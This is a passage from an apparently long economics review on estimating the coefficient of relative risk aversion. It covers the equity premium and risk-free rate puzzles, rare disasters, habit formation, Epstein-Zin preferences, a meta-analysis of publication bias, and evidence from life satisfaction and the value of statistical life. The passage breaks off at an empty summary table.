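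In their 1985 paper, Mehra and Prescott took an upper limit of 10 for γ from other evidence and calculated how large a premium the model could then produce. They did not offer 47.6 as an estimate of how risk averse people are. They think it a bad idea to estimate γ from stock returns while assuming that markets have no frictions, and compare it to measuring gravity by dropping a feather from the Leaning Tower of Pisa and ignoring air resistance. Many economists have nevertheless fitted the Euler equation directly to such data, and there are enough of these studies for a meta-analysis.

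### The risk-free rate puzzle

The condition for bills gives a second formula:

ln R_f = −ln β + γμ − ½γ²σ²

The first term reflects impatience, which raises the interest rate. The second reflects growth, because people who expect to be richer want to borrow against their future income. They can't all borrow at once, so the interest rate must rise until they no longer want to. The third reflects precautionary saving, which lowers the rate because people who fear a bad year want to hold safe assets.

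With γ = 10 and β = 0.99, the bill formula gives

ln R_f = 0.010 + 0.172 − 0.0625 = 0.120

With relative risk aversion of 10 and a discount factor of 0.99, the standard power-utility model predicts that bills pay 12.7 percent a year and stocks 14.1 percent, a premium of 1.4 points. The actual bill rate was 0.8 percent and the actual premium 6.18 points. Philippe Weil named the overly high predicted bill rate the risk-free rate puzzle in 1989. It arises because, under power utility, a strong dislike of risk implies a strong dislike of rising consumption. Epstein-Zin preferences, and the long-run risk models built on them, remove this link.

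Mehra and Prescott's 1985 paper reported an even smaller maximum premium, 0.35 points, because it also limited the bill rate. It allowed only combinations of γ up to 10 and β up to 1 that gave a bill rate between 0 and 4 percent, which excludes the 12.7 percent rate. In the formulas above, a 4 percent bill rate and β = 1 allow a γ of about 2.5, which gives a premium of 0.33 points. The 1985 model differs slightly in that growth switches between two rates. Adding company debt, which makes shares riskier, raised that model's premium by less than a tenth of a point.

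At γ = 47.6 the precautionary term (1.42) exceeds the growth term (0.82). A patient household would want to save so much in safe assets that bills would lose nearly half their value each year. Raising the bill rate to 0.8 percent requires a β of 0.55, which means the household values utility a year from now at little more than half as much as utility today.

Mehra calls the solution with β = 0.55 and γ = 47.6 a "knife edge". If β stays at 0.55, lowering γ to 45 raises the bill rate to about 12 percent, and raising γ to 50 lowers it to about −9 percent. One extra percentage point of expected growth would raise the bill rate by roughly 48 points. Yet South Korea grew much faster than the United States in the 1980s, and its interest rates were not appreciably higher.

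Assuming a more patient household (a higher β) doesn't solve the problem either. *The subjective discount factor and the coefficient of relative risk aversion* (Pepin, 2016) shows that the model has an equilibrium share price only if β is below a ceiling that depends on γ. Above the ceiling, the discounted value of all future dividends is infinite. For γ = 55, which Fischer Black proposed as a solution to the puzzle, the ceiling is 0.41. For γ = 47.6, Pepin's formula gives a ceiling of 0.57, barely above the required β of 0.55.

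### Covariance instead of variance

The variance of consumption growth appears in the formula only because the model treats dividends and consumption as identical. Under that assumption, stock returns would have the same standard deviation as consumption growth, 3.6 percent, but the actual figure was 16.5 percent. Without the assumption, the log premium equals γ times the covariance between log consumption growth and the log stock return. This covariance is the product of their standard deviations and their correlation.

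For 1889 to 1978, the product of the standard deviations of stock returns and consumption growth is about 0.0054. If the two had been perfectly correlated, γ would be about 11. Mankiw and Zeldes found a correlation of 0.40 in nearly the same years, which makes the covariance about 0.0022 and γ about 27.

Data from after the Second World War raise the estimate of γ again. Cochrane (2008) calculates in *Financial Markets and the Real Economy* that American stocks returned about 8 percentage points more than bonds with a standard deviation of 16 percent, while consumption growth had a standard deviation of only 1.5 percent. Dividing 0.08 by 0.16 × 0.015 gives a γ of 33 if stock returns and consumption growth are perfectly correlated, and any lower correlation makes γ larger.

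| American data | Correlation of stocks and consumption | γ |
|---|---|---|
| 1889–1978, variance of consumption | Not used | 47.6 |
| 1889–1978, perfect correlation | 1 | 11 |
| 1889–1978, measured correlation | 0.40 | 27 |
| Postwar, perfect correlation | 1 | 33 |
| Postwar, highest correlation among several consumption measures | 0.41 | 80 |
| Postwar, quarterly correlation | 0.2 | 165 |

"Nearly 50" is one value in a wide range. In 1987, Sanford Grossman, Angelo Melino and Robert Shiller obtained values from 13.8 to 398, depending on the data set. But even the smallest value in the table, which is based on an assumed correlation far above any measured one, is higher than the estimates from labour supply and from gambles over lifetime income.

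Stock returns can also give a low γ if the economist leaves consumption out. The standard portfolio model sets the share of wealth held in stocks equal to the premium divided by γ times the variance of returns. With a premium of 8 percent and a standard deviation of 16 percent, someone who holds only stocks has a γ of 3.1. But the same model makes consumption proportional to wealth, so this person's consumption growth should also have a standard deviation of 16 percent a year. The figure for aggregate consumption is about a tenth of that. The difference between a γ of 3 and a γ of 33 comes entirely from how steady consumption is.

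### How large and how lasting is the premium?

All these values of γ are proportional to the premium, and 90 years of data give only an imprecise estimate of it. Mehra and Prescott's estimate of 6.18 points had a standard error of 1.76, so a 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 2.7 to 9.6 points. With the variance of 0.00125, γ could be between 21 and 73. With 50 years of data the standard error is about 2.8 points, so a premium of 6 points is only about two standard errors above zero.

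The premium has persisted since the puzzle became famous. Dimson, Marsh and Staunton (2026) report in *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2026* that American stocks returned 6.6 percent a year after inflation from 1900 to 2025, and bills 0.5 percent. These are compound rates, which are lower than simple averages for a volatile asset. The gap would be roughly 8 percentage points using simple averages, as Mehra and Prescott did. Stocks were the best-performing asset class in all 21 countries with continuous records.

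The premium varies considerably by country and period. Mehra and Prescott's later figures include 4.6 points for Britain from 1947 to 1999, 6.6 for Germany from 1978 to 1997 and 3.3 for Japan from 1970 to 1999. In the United States the premium was 3.9 points from 1889 to 1933 and 8.9 from 1934 to 2000. UBS, which publishes the yearbook, put the worldwide premium over bills at 4.3 points a year for the first 25 years of this century. Halving the postwar American premium would halve the values in the table, which would still leave γ between about 16 and 80 for the postwar years.

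Stephen Brown, William Goetzmann and Stephen Ross suggested in 1995 that the American record overstates the returns investors could have expected from stocks, because economists study a market that happened to survive. Mehra and Prescott reply that bondholders fared no better than stockholders when markets collapsed. Inflation wiped out German government bonds in the 1920s, and holders of Russian and Chinese bonds lost their money after the revolutions. Studying a surviving market may therefore raise the measured average return on both assets without widening the gap between them.

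Some of the premium may also have nothing to do with risk. Ellen McGrattan and Prescott point out that the American tax rate on company payouts to shareholders fell from 43 percent in 1955–1962 to 17 percent in 1987–2000, while changes in the law let pension funds hold shares. If investors had not expected this, part of the postwar return was a windfall, and an economist who treats it as a reward for risk overestimates γ. The argument doesn't cover the decades before 1960, which they explain by investors' fear of another depression or the end of capitalism.

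### Rare disasters

Narayana Kocherlakota showed in a 1990s survey that both puzzles arise in any model with power utility or something close to it, complete markets (in which people can insure every risk) and costless trading. In 1988, Thomas Rietz kept all three assumptions but added a small chance each year of a very large fall in consumption.

With γ = 10, a 25 percent fall in consumption makes an extra dollar 18 times as valuable, because 0.75^(−10) is about 18. Investors will pay a lot for an asset that keeps its value in a year like that, even if one comes only once a century. Adding a 1 percent yearly chance of such a fall to the lognormal formulas helps with both puzzles. It raises the premium from 1.4 points to nearly 5 and, with β = 0.99, lowers the bill rate from 12.7 percent to about −3.5 percent. A slightly lower β brings the bill rate back to the observed value.

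Mehra and Prescott objected that American consumption had not fallen by 25 percent in any year on record. They also pointed out that Rietz's model implies lower interest rates when a disaster becomes more likely. Fear of another depression was presumably high just after the Second World War and then faded, and the danger of nuclear war was greater before the Cuban missile crisis than after it. Interest rates did not move as the model implied they would.

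Robert Barro answered the first objection in 2006 by looking beyond the United States. In 35 countries during the twentieth century, he counted 60 falls in output per person of at least 15 percent, a chance of about 1.7 percent per country per year. The average fall was 29 percent and the largest 64 percent. With γ = 4, his model gave a premium of 3.6 percentage points, or 5.4 after allowing for company debt, compared with 0.2 without disasters. The largest falls account for most of the premium because, at γ = 4, a fall of 29 percent makes a dollar about 4 times as valuable, and a fall of 64 percent about 60 times.

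The result depends on how disasters unfold. Barro treated each one as a single permanent drop, but most lasted several years, and countries often recovered some of the loss. Emi Nakamura, Jón Steinsson and co-authors estimated in 2013 that about half of the typical fall was later reversed, and they needed a γ of about 6.4 to match the premium. Bills are also less safe in a disaster than the simplest version assumes, as the German and Russian cases show. Still, rare disasters bring γ to between 4 and 6 without changing the utility function, which is close to the value of about 4 from Barsky and colleagues' job gambles.

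### Habit formation

Another approach changes the utility function so that people judge consumption against what they are used to. If h is the habitual level, utility is

u = (c − h)^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

George Constantinides used a model of this kind in 1990. John Campbell and John Cochrane's version of 1999, the best known, makes h a slowly moving average of what everyone in the economy has consumed. The coefficient of relative risk aversion, −c·u″/u′, is no longer γ but

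γ/(1 − h/c)

If habit is 80 percent of consumption, the coefficient is 5γ. Campbell and Cochrane set γ to 2 and habit, on average, to about 94 percent of consumption, which gives a coefficient of about 35. A household that spends $50,000 then has about $2,850 above its habit. Losing $500 removes more than a sixth of that margin and makes an extra dollar 47 percent more valuable, compared with 2 percent under ordinary power utility with γ = 2.

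The model matches the average premium and explains why it is higher in recessions, when consumption falls towards habit and investors become more cautious. It also keeps the bill rate low and steady, because the extra demand for safe saving in a recession offsets the wish to borrow. But the model still implies high risk aversion. The 2 is a parameter of the curve, while risk aversion by the usual definition averages around 35, never falls much below 20, and is far higher in a bad recession. Mehra and Prescott conclude that habit models solve the risk-free rate puzzle better than the equity premium puzzle.

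Some economists doubt that investors' risk aversion swings so widely. If it did, people would hold a larger share of their wealth in stocks as they grew richer relative to their habits. Breunig and Freestone found no clear sign of this among Australian households, whose portfolios fitted a constant γ. Other economists drop this kind of utility function altogether. One alternative is myopic loss aversion, in which investors check their portfolios often and weigh losses more heavily than gains.

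### Limited stock ownership

National consumption includes the spending of people who own no shares. The Euler equation for stocks doesn't apply to them, and there is no reason to expect their consumption to move with the stock market. In the mid-1980s only about a quarter of American families owned shares.

Mankiw and Zeldes used a household survey to separate the spending of shareholders from that of other families. Shareholders' consumption was more variable and more closely tied to stock returns, and the implied γ was about 35 for shareholders, compared with about 100 for all families. The survey recorded only food, which people cut less than other spending when they lose money, so 35 is probably too high. Yacine Aït-Sahalia, Jonathan Parker and Motohiro Yogo later used sales of luxury goods and found a γ less than a tenth of the estimate from national consumption data.

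Mankiw and Zeldes still averaged consumption across shareholders, which hides the losses of individual households. People lose their jobs mostly in recessions, when share prices are also low, so stocks do badly when some of their owners most need money. Constantinides and Darrell Duffie built a model on this idea in 1996. Alon Brav, Constantinides and Christopher Geczy tested the Euler equation on the consumption of individual households and could not reject it for a γ between 2 and 4. When they used average consumption per person, they rejected it at every γ.

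Mehra questions whether incomes vary enough to explain the equity premium with a low γ. A household can draw on its savings to cover a temporary loss of income, so its consumption hardly changes. Only lasting losses that nobody can insure produce a large premium. Household surveys also contain many errors, which make tests on individual consumption less reliable.

Borrowing limits may matter too. In a model by Constantinides, John Donaldson and Mehra, young people would like to borrow to buy shares, because their future income comes mainly from wages, which don't move closely with the stock market. Banks won't lend against future wages, so middle-aged people hold the shares. They need a larger premium because their retirement depends heavily on stock prices. Limited ownership doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, though, because the premium should then have shrunk as ownership spread.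 Nearly half of American households held shares by 1998, yet the premium has been larger since 1934 than it was before.

### Mismeasured or slowly adjusted consumption

The covariance may also be low partly because of how consumption is measured. Statisticians estimate consumption over a whole quarter or year, fill gaps by interpolation and smooth out errors, while stock returns are measured between two dates. In 2011, Alexi Savov used a cruder measure of consumption, the amount of garbage Americans throw away. It varied more than official consumption and moved more closely with stocks, so the implied γ was 17, compared with 81 from the official data. But garbage reflects only goods that leave waste, and 17 is still far above the values from labour supply.

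People may also take time to adjust their spending when their wealth changes. Someone who reviews their spending once a year won't change it in the week after a crash, so consumption in a given quarter reflects only part of the latest change in wealth. In 2001, Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson calculated how much this biases estimates of γ that assume immediate adjustment. If people adjust every D quarters, quarterly data give a γ that is 6D times too high. With yearly adjustment the factor is 24, which would reduce the postwar estimate of 165 to about 7.

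If people are merely slow to adjust their consumption, it should eventually catch up with wealth. Cochrane notes that if wealth rises by 16 percent in a year and consumption by only 2 percent, either consumption must eventually rise by another 14 percent or wealth must fall back. Martin Lettau and Sydney Ludvigson found that most of the adjustment comes through changes in wealth, because unusually high share prices tend to precede low returns. Delay can therefore account for some of the weak link between stocks and consumption, but much of the rise in wealth in a good year is lost before people spend it.

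## Separating dislike of risk from dislike of change over time

Power utility uses a single parameter, γ, for both dislike of risk and dislike of changes in consumption over time. An economist who fits it to consumption data to measure how people feel about risk may therefore measure how they save instead.

### Why power utility ties the two together

Suppose a dollar lent today grows to R dollars next year, with certainty. A household lends until a dollar spent now is worth as much to it as R dollars spent next year, allowing for its patience β. With power utility this means

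c₁^(−γ) = β·R·c₂^(−γ), so c₂/c₁ = (β·R)^(1/γ)

If R rises by 1 percent, consumption next year rises by 1/γ percent relative to consumption this year. The elasticity of intertemporal substitution, ψ, is therefore 1/γ, which is 0.5 at γ = 2 and about 0.02 at γ = 48. The example contains no risk, and γ appears in it only because power utility uses the same curve to add up years as it does to average over the outcomes of a gamble.

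### Saving or risk?

Hall (1988), in *Intertemporal Substitution in Consumption*, estimated this relationship from American data. With uncertain returns it becomes a straight line:

expected growth of ln c = ψ × expected real return + constant

After the Second World War, expected returns on shares, Treasury bills and savings accounts varied, while consumption growth changed very little. Hall concluded that ψ was unlikely to be much above 0.1 and might be zero. Under power utility, γ would then be about 10 or more, and possibly infinite. Hall found this inconsistent with the risks people willingly take, but did not find it odd that people hardly change their saving when interest rates move.

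Hall could point to Larry Selden's 1978 two-period model. It uses one curve to convert uncertain future consumption into an equally good sure amount, and a second to weigh that amount against consumption now. Hall's straight line also follows from this model, and its slope depends only on the second curve.

Lars Hansen and Kenneth Singleton had used essentially the same equation in 1983, called the parameter risk aversion, and found it small. A small γ means a large ψ, so their result contradicts Hall's even if power utility is correct. *Risk aversion vs. intertemporal substitution* attributes the conflict to asset returns and consumption growth being so hard to predict that the data contain little information about the parameter. Regressing consumption growth on returns tends to give a slope near zero, and so does regressing returns on consumption growth. The first slope estimates ψ and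 the second estimates 1/ψ, so the first regression suggests a small ψ and the second a large one.

Kocherlakota (1990), in *Disentangling the Coefficient of Relative Risk Aversion*, reached the opposite conclusion to Hall. If consumption growth is independent from year to year, estimates of γ under power utility do measure risk aversion, and models that separate dislike of risk from dislike of change over time explain asset prices no better than power utility does. He found this fairly accurate for model economies fitted to annual American data.

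Both can be right, because they rely on different features of the data. Hall measured how consumption growth responds when the interest rate changes. In Kocherlakota's economy the outlook for growth is the same every year, so the interest rate never changes and Hall's regression cannot be estimated. The gap between the returns on stocks and bills remains, and Hall agreed that such gaps reveal something about risk aversion. So γ probably describes saving when it is estimated from changes in one asset's return over time, and risk aversion when it is estimated from the equity premium.

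### Epstein-Zin preferences

In the late 1980s Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin, and independently Philippe Weil, extended the separation to any number of years. They built on a theory by David Kreps and Evan Porteus. The value V of a household's position combines consumption now with the value V′ of its uncertain position next year:

CE = (E[V′^(1−γ)])^(1/(1−γ))

V = [(1−β)·c^(1−1/ψ) + β·CE^(1−1/ψ)]^(1/(1−1/ψ))

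The upper equation uses γ to convert next year's uncertain value, V′, into its certainty equivalent, CE. The lower equation uses ψ to weigh CE against consumption now. V′ already includes the value of all later years, so the two equations cover the whole future. If ψ equals 1/γ, they reduce to power utility.

Two hypothetical people, Anna and Ben, both have a γ of 5 and give equal weight to this year and next. Anna's ψ is 1/3 and Ben's is 1.5. The last column adds a third person with the same γ but power utility, whose ψ must therefore be 0.2.

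| | Anna | Ben | Power utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure amount as good as an even chance of $50,000 or $100,000 | $58,600 | $58,600 | $58,600 |
| Steady amount as good as $50,000 this year and $100,000 next | $63,200 | $72,100 | $58,600 |
| Rise in next year's consumption relative to this year's if the interest rate goes from 0 to 10 percent | 3.2% | 15.4% | 1.9% |
| Share of wealth in stocks, with a premium of 8 percent and a standard deviation of 16 percent | 62.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% |

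Anna and Ben would buy the same insurance and hold the same portfolio if returns are independent from year to year. Ben would give up about $5,800 of the $150,000 total to have a steady income, and Anna would give up about $23,500.

The formula also determines whether a household cares when it learns about its future consumption. If γ is greater than 1/ψ, the household wants to learn early, even if it can do nothing with the news. Anna and Ben both have this preference, while people with power utility don't care when they find out. *Disentangling Risk Aversion and Intertemporal Substitution Through a Reference Level* argues that the formula doesn't completely separate dislike of risk from dislike of change over time, and that economists shouldn't interpret γ as a simple Arrow-Pratt coefficient without regard to ψ.

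### Stocks and bills again

Weil (1989), in *The Equity Premium Puzzle and the Risk-Free Rate Puzzle*, put these preferences into Mehra and Prescott's economy. If growth is independent from year to year, the equity premium depends on γ and not on ψ. The household still values an extra dollar next year in proportion to x^(−γ), where x is consumption growth, and ψ changes only the constant in front. This also explains Kocherlakota's result, since an economist who sees only the premium can't tell such a household from one with power utility and a different β.

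The bill rate does depend on ψ. With the lognormal growth of the previous section, it is

ln R_f = −ln β + μ/ψ − ½σ²·[γ + (γ−1)/ψ]

Here are its predictions for American growth between 1889 and 1978, with β = 0.99.

| γ | ψ | Bill rate | Equity premium, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 (power utility) | 12.7% | 1.4 |
| 10 | 1/3 | 3.9% | 1.3 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.6% | 1.3 |
| 47.6 | 1 | −3.1% | 5.9 |
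| Actual | | 0.8% | 6.2 |

Separating the two attitudes helps match the bill rate but does not lower the γ needed to match the premium. With γ = 47.6 and ψ = 1, a β of 0.95 matches both returns, whereas power utility needed a β of 0.55. Weil found much the same with growth that switches between two rates. A γ of 45, a ψ of 0.1 and a β of 0.95 gave a premium of 5.7 percent and a bill rate of 0.85 percent, but he considered that γ implausible. With γ at 1 and ψ still at 0.1, the premium was below half a percent and the bill rate above 20 percent.

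Estimating γ with these preferences brings a new difficulty. An asset's risk now depends on its covariance with the return on the household's total wealth as well as with consumption. As *Risk Aversion and Intertemporal Substitution in the Capital Asset Pricing Model* puts it, the true risk of an asset is an average of the two. With θ = (1−γ)/(1−1/ψ), the premium on stocks is roughly

(θ/ψ)·cov(consumption, stocks) + (1−θ)·cov(wealth, stocks)

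Nobody observes the return on total wealth, which includes future wages, so economists often use a stock index instead. The postwar figures are an 8 percent premium, standard deviations of 16 percent for stock returns and 1.5 percent for consumption growth, and a correlation of 0.41 between the two. Under power utility, these gave a γ of about 80. If stocks stand for all wealth, the same figures give a γ of 1.7 when ψ is 1.5 and −3.8 when ψ is 1/3. Epstein and Zin's early estimates were close to 1. Such low values have the same weakness as the simple portfolio model, which implies that consumption should swing as much as the stock market does.

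### How readily people shift consumption

Havranek (2015), in *Measuring Intertemporal Substitution*, examined 2,735 estimates of ψ from 169 published studies. Researchers had too often discarded negative and insignificant results, which raised the average estimate by about 0.5. After correction for this bias, estimates from national data averaged zero, in line with Hall's result. Estimates from individual households that hold assets averaged 0.3 to 0.4, and one third is a common summary of the literature. Under power utility, a ψ of one third would make γ about 3.

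ψ varies between groups. Havránek, Horváth and colleagues (2014), in *Cross-Country Heterogeneity in Intertemporal Substitution*, found larger values in rich countries and where more people own shares. Studies of rich households and asset holders also give larger values.

In 2020 Michael Best, James Cloyne, Ethan Ilzetzki and Henrik Kleven estimated ψ using the fact that British mortgage lenders charge a higher rate on the whole loan once it passes certain fractions of the house's value. Suppose the rate rises by a quarter of a point when a loan on a £200,000 house exceeds £150,000. Someone who borrows £152,000 pays an extra £380 a year because of the last £2,000, which is like paying 19 percent on that £2,000 on top of the normal interest. People who readily shift consumption over time would cut their loans from well above the threshold to get under it, so a higher ψ means more people doing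 this. The estimate was about 0.1, and it barely depended on what the economists assumed about risk aversion.

The low bill rate is instead evidence for a higher ψ. With γ = 10, the formula gives a bill rate as low as 0.8 percent only if ψ is at least 0.8, unless the household cares more about next year than about this one. Most direct estimates of ψ are well below 0.8.

### Long-run risk

Ravi Bansal and Amir Yaron used the separation in 2004 to explain the equity premium with a much lower γ. In their model, expected consumption growth drifts slowly, and the effect of news about it takes nearly three years to halve. A typical piece of news changes expected monthly growth by only 0.03 percentage points, which is very hard to detect in the data, but it eventually moves consumption by 1.6 percent, about twice as much as an ordinary monthly surprise.

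Under power utility, investors want no separate compensation for the risk of bad news about expected growth. With Epstein-Zin preferences, such news lowers V′ at once, and investors want compensation proportional to γ − 1/ψ for bearing that risk. Shares carry the risk only if their prices fall on bad news. In the model, dividends respond to expected growth three times as strongly as consumption does, while interest rates respond by 1/ψ, so share prices move in proportion to 3 − 1/ψ.

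With γ = 10 and ψ = 0.5, the model gives a premium of 1.2 points and a bill rate of 4.9 percent. Raising ψ to 1.5 changes these to 4.2 points and 1.3 percent. When Bansal and Yaron also let uncertainty vary over time, the premium rises to 6.8 points and the bill rate falls to 0.9 percent, close to the American averages since 1929. Lowering γ to 7.5 then reduces the premium to 4.0 points. So the model lowers the γ needed from nearly 50 to 10, the highest value Mehra and Prescott had allowed.

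Bansal and Yaron's explanation also depends heavily on ψ. At Havranek's value of a third, 3 − 1/ψ is zero, so share prices do not respond to news about long-run growth and the extra premium disappears. Bansal and Yaron answered that changes in uncertainty bias estimates of ψ from regressions like Hall's towards zero. Jason Beeler and John Campbell objected in 2012 that share prices predict consumption growth well in the model but hardly at all in American data. Another difficulty is the household's taste for early news. Epstein, Emmanuel Farhi and Tomasz Strzalecki calculated in 2014 that the household in the model would permanently give up a quarter or more of its consumption to learn next month what its future consumption will be.

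### A thousand estimates of γ

Elminejad and colleagues collected estimates of γ from studies that use the consumption Euler equation, separate dislike of risk from dislike of change over time, and report a standard error. They screened the first 1,500 results of a Google Scholar search and found 1,021 estimates in 92 studies. Nine tenths of the estimates use Epstein-Zin preferences, and a third use long-run risk models. For comparison, they gathered 446 calibrated values, assumed by modellers, from 200 other studies. The version published in the *Journal of Economic Surveys* in 2025 gives the same main results.

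| | Economics journals | Finance journals |
|---|---|---|
| Number of estimates | 590 | 431 |
| Mean estimate | 7.5 | 45 |
| Median estimate | 1.26 | 17.8 |
| Mean calibrated value | 17.1 | 11.1 |
| Median calibrated value | 6 | 6 |

The means are so far above the medians because a few estimates are enormous. The standard deviation of the finance estimates is 145.

Selective reporting can make published estimates rise with their standard errors. Suppose the true γ is 1. A study with a standard error of 0.1 will find something near 1 and report it. A study with a standard error of 5 could easily find −6 or 8. A negative γ looks like a mistake, so the researcher tries another specification or drops the result. An estimate of 8 doesn't raise the same suspicion, because theory sets no upper limit on γ, and a researcher who wants statistical significance needs at least 10. The published estimates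 from imprecise studies are therefore mostly large. With full reporting, they would scatter evenly on both sides of the true value.

Elminejad and colleagues fitted a line through the estimates and their standard errors. The line's value at a standard error of zero shows what a perfectly precise study would find. That value was 0.7 to 1.1 in economics and 1.1 to 3.2 in finance, depending on how they weighted the studies. The true relationship may not be a straight line, so they tried five other corrections.

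| Correction | How it works | Economics | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequately powered estimates | Averages only estimates precise enough to detect the effect reliably | 1.17 | 2.54 |
| Selection model | Gives more weight to the kinds of result that rarely reach print | 0.91 | 11.20 |
| Stem method | Uses the most precise estimates and stops where adding more would do harm | 0.47 | 6.10 |
| Kinked line | Lets selection fade out among very precise estimates | 1.09 | 2.39 |
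| p-uniform* | Uses only the distribution of p-values | 0.37 | 0.63 |

Most of these methods assume that, without selective reporting, estimates would be uncorrelated with their standard errors. The selection model, which gives the 11.2, fails a test of its assumptions because the correlation in finance is still 0.53 after reweighting, when it should be zero. The p-uniform* method doesn't assume that estimates and standard errors are unrelated, and it gives values below 1 in both fields. Elminejad and colleagues think it is conceptually the best suited to this literature, but they settle on about 1 for economics and 2 to 7 for finance, which they call a conservative reading of the bias.

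The figure of 7 comes from a further analysis that relates the estimates to 30 features of the studies. It averages over many possible regressions, then predicts what a study following good practice, without selective reporting, would find. The prediction is 1.2 for economics and 7.2 for finance. Both are very imprecise, with a 95 percent interval from −3.9 to 18.2 for finance, so this analysis alone cannot show that the fields differ.

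In the same exercise, estimates for stockholders are about 6 lower than those for mixed samples, and the predicted value for stockholders is 1.5. Without adjustment, estimates average about 10 for stockholders and 53 for people without shares. A simpler regression gives the same difference of 6 between stockholders and mixed samples, but it is not statistically significant at the usual levels. The average of 53 may also be partly due to applying the Euler equation for stocks to people who own none.

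### Estimated and calibrated values

The most common calibrated value is 10, while the most common estimate is 1. Many modellers simply adopt 10 because it is Mehra and Prescott's upper limit, and a high value also helps those whose models need a large equity premium. In economics, calibrated values are well above the estimates even before correction. In finance, the raw estimates are higher than the calibrated values, but the corrected estimates are lower.

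Elminejad and colleagues recommend that modellers set relative risk aversion (γ) to 1 in economics and to between 2 and 7 in finance. They warn that a γ of 1 does not justify logarithmic utility, which would also set the elasticity of intertemporal substitution (ψ) to 1, when estimates are nearer a third. Power utility with γ = 3 implies a ψ of one third, so it fits the finance evidence on both parameters reasonably well.

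### Is the correction too strong?

Estimates can be linked to their standard errors without any selective reporting. Two of the power-utility estimates for 1889 to 1978, 11 and 27, come from dividing the same equity premium by different covariances. Dividing the premium's standard error of 1.76 points by those covariances gives standard errors for γ of 3.3 and 8, so both estimates are about 3.4 times their standard errors. If an economist reported every result from several consumption series, the estimates would therefore lie on a straight line through zero when plotted against their standard errors, and the line method would give a corrected γ of zero. In the finance studies, the slope within individual studies was 3.5, close to this ratio.

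Epstein-Zin estimates follow a more complicated formula, but many have the same problem, because consumption that hardly moves with stocks makes the estimate of γ both large and imprecise. Elminejad and colleagues accept that methods can affect estimates and standard errors together. As evidence, they show that the two remain linked among estimates with p-values below 0.005, which would probably be published anyway. This check is weak because every estimate in that group must be at least 2.8 times its standard error, which itself creates a link. They also found suspicious patterns in the p-values of the whole sample, but not in economics or finance separately.

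Selective reporting probably inflates the published average, since fewer negative estimates of γ are published than chance would produce. The drop from 45 to between 2 and 7 makes the size of this inflation in the finance estimates look much more certain than it is.

Elminejad and colleagues sorted studies by the journals that published them, so two studies with the same method can end up in different groups. But estimates of γ in finance journals are still about 6 higher after allowing for differences in data and methods. Elminejad and colleagues suggest that a few influential papers with very high estimates set the standard in finance. Subject matter is probably another reason, since finance studies concentrate on asset returns, while economics studies often fit a model of the whole economy, in which the equity premium is at most one target among many. At γ = 1, the basic model gives a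 premium of about a tenth of a percentage point, so matching a premium of 6 points requires a higher γ. If the premium has causes that the model leaves out, such as losses that households cannot insure, the estimate of γ will be too high, and publishing every result would not correct it.

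## How much the shape of the utility curve explains

Most estimates of γ depend on an assumed utility curve, usually power utility. If extra money loses value faster or more slowly than the curve implies, or if γ changes with wealth or with the size of a loss, some of the disagreement among the estimates of 0.4, 1 and 48 could come from assuming the wrong curve. Economists can check how fast extra money loses value without using money gambles.

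### Life satisfaction

Layard, Mayraz and Nickell (2007), in *The Marginal Utility of Income*, compared household income with how happy or satisfied people said they were. They used six surveys covering more than 50 countries between 1972 and 2005, with about 212,000 answers from people aged 30 to 55. They controlled for age, sex, education, marital status, employment, and differences between countries and years.

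The estimate of γ comes from comparing how much successive doublings of income add to satisfaction. If γ were 1, the step from $20,000 to $40,000 would add as much as the step from $40,000 to $80,000. In the surveys the second step added about a sixth less, which corresponds to a γ of 1.26. At that value, an extra dollar is worth 42 percent as much to someone with twice the income.

Layard and colleagues (*Journal of Public Economics*, 2008) report a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.16 to 1.37. Separate estimates for the six surveys range from 1.19 to 1.34, and those for men and women, younger and older people, and three levels of education range from 1.13 to 1.27.

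One objection is that a step from 8 to 9 may represent more extra satisfaction than a step from 4 to 5, because people run out of room near the top of the scale. In a German survey that questioned the same people every year, Layard and colleagues found that answers varied less from year to year among people near the top, which suggests that the scale is compressed there. Correcting for this lowered γ only to 1.24. The correction is small because people with twice the income report only a quarter to a half of a point more on a ten-point scale, and a curved scale is nearly straight over such a short distance.

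Later evidence gives a similar value. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth reported on more than 33,000 employed Americans who had rated their feelings on their phones at random moments. Their well-being rose by the same amount for each doubling of income, even above $80,000 a year. This pattern corresponds to a γ of 1.

All these estimates assume that a point on the scale means the same to everyone. Hammitt (2026), in *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals*, points out that no objective method can confirm this. He adds that it is often unclear whether people are rating their present feelings or their whole lives.

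### What people pay for safety

The value of a statistical life is the rate at which people trade money for a lower risk of death. Someone who would pay $1,000 to reduce that risk by 1 in 10,000 has a value of $10 million. In the simplest model death has a utility of zero, and a person with income y and a risk of death p has the value

u(y) / [(1 − p)·u′(y)]

If income rises by 1 percent, u′ falls by γ percent, which by itself raises the value of a statistical life by γ percent. The numerator also rises, because a richer life is worth more, so the value of a statistical life always rises by more than γ percent.

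Louis Kaplow pointed out in 2005 that estimates of the value of a statistical life conflicted with high estimates of relative risk aversion (γ). Studies published by then had found that the value of a statistical life rose by only 0.5 to 0.6 percent for each 1 percent rise in income, so γ had to be below 0.6. At γ = 2, a person with twice the income would pay more than four times as much for the same safety, while the published estimates implied about one and a half times as much.

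Later estimates are higher but vary. In 2010 Thomas Kniesner, Kip Viscusi and James Ziliak estimated about 1.4 for American workers. In 2017 Viscusi and Clayton Masterman estimated 0.5 to 0.7 for the United States and slightly above 1 for other countries. Many of these estimates come from the extra pay in dangerous jobs, which is hard to separate from differences in workers' skills, so they cannot rule out a γ of 1.3. But they make a γ of 10 very hard to believe, because a person with twice the income would then pay more than 1,000 times as much for the same safety.

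### Official values

Governments need a value of γ if they want to give more weight to costs and benefits that fall on poor people. The usual weight is the ratio of median income to the person's income, raised to the power γ. At γ = 1.3, a dollar for someone on half the median income counts about two and a half times as much as a dollar for someone on the median.

The 2022 edition of the *Green Book*, the British Treasury's guide to appraising public spending, recommended 1.3 for this purpose, based on the life-satisfaction surveys, and used 1 for discounting future benefits. The White House budget office recommended 1.4 in 2023, but Hammitt notes that the government revoked this guidance in 2025 and went back to the 2003 version, which does not endorse such weights.

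A proposal published by Equitable Growth (2025) would fix the weights at 5 for household incomes below about $14,000 and at 0.2 for those above about $140,000, after taxes and benefits, because academics know little about marginal utility outside this range. About 85 percent of American households fall within it. The weight at the lower limit is 25 times the weight at the upper limit, for a tenth of the income, which corresponds to γ = 1.4.

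| Evidence | γ |
|---|---|
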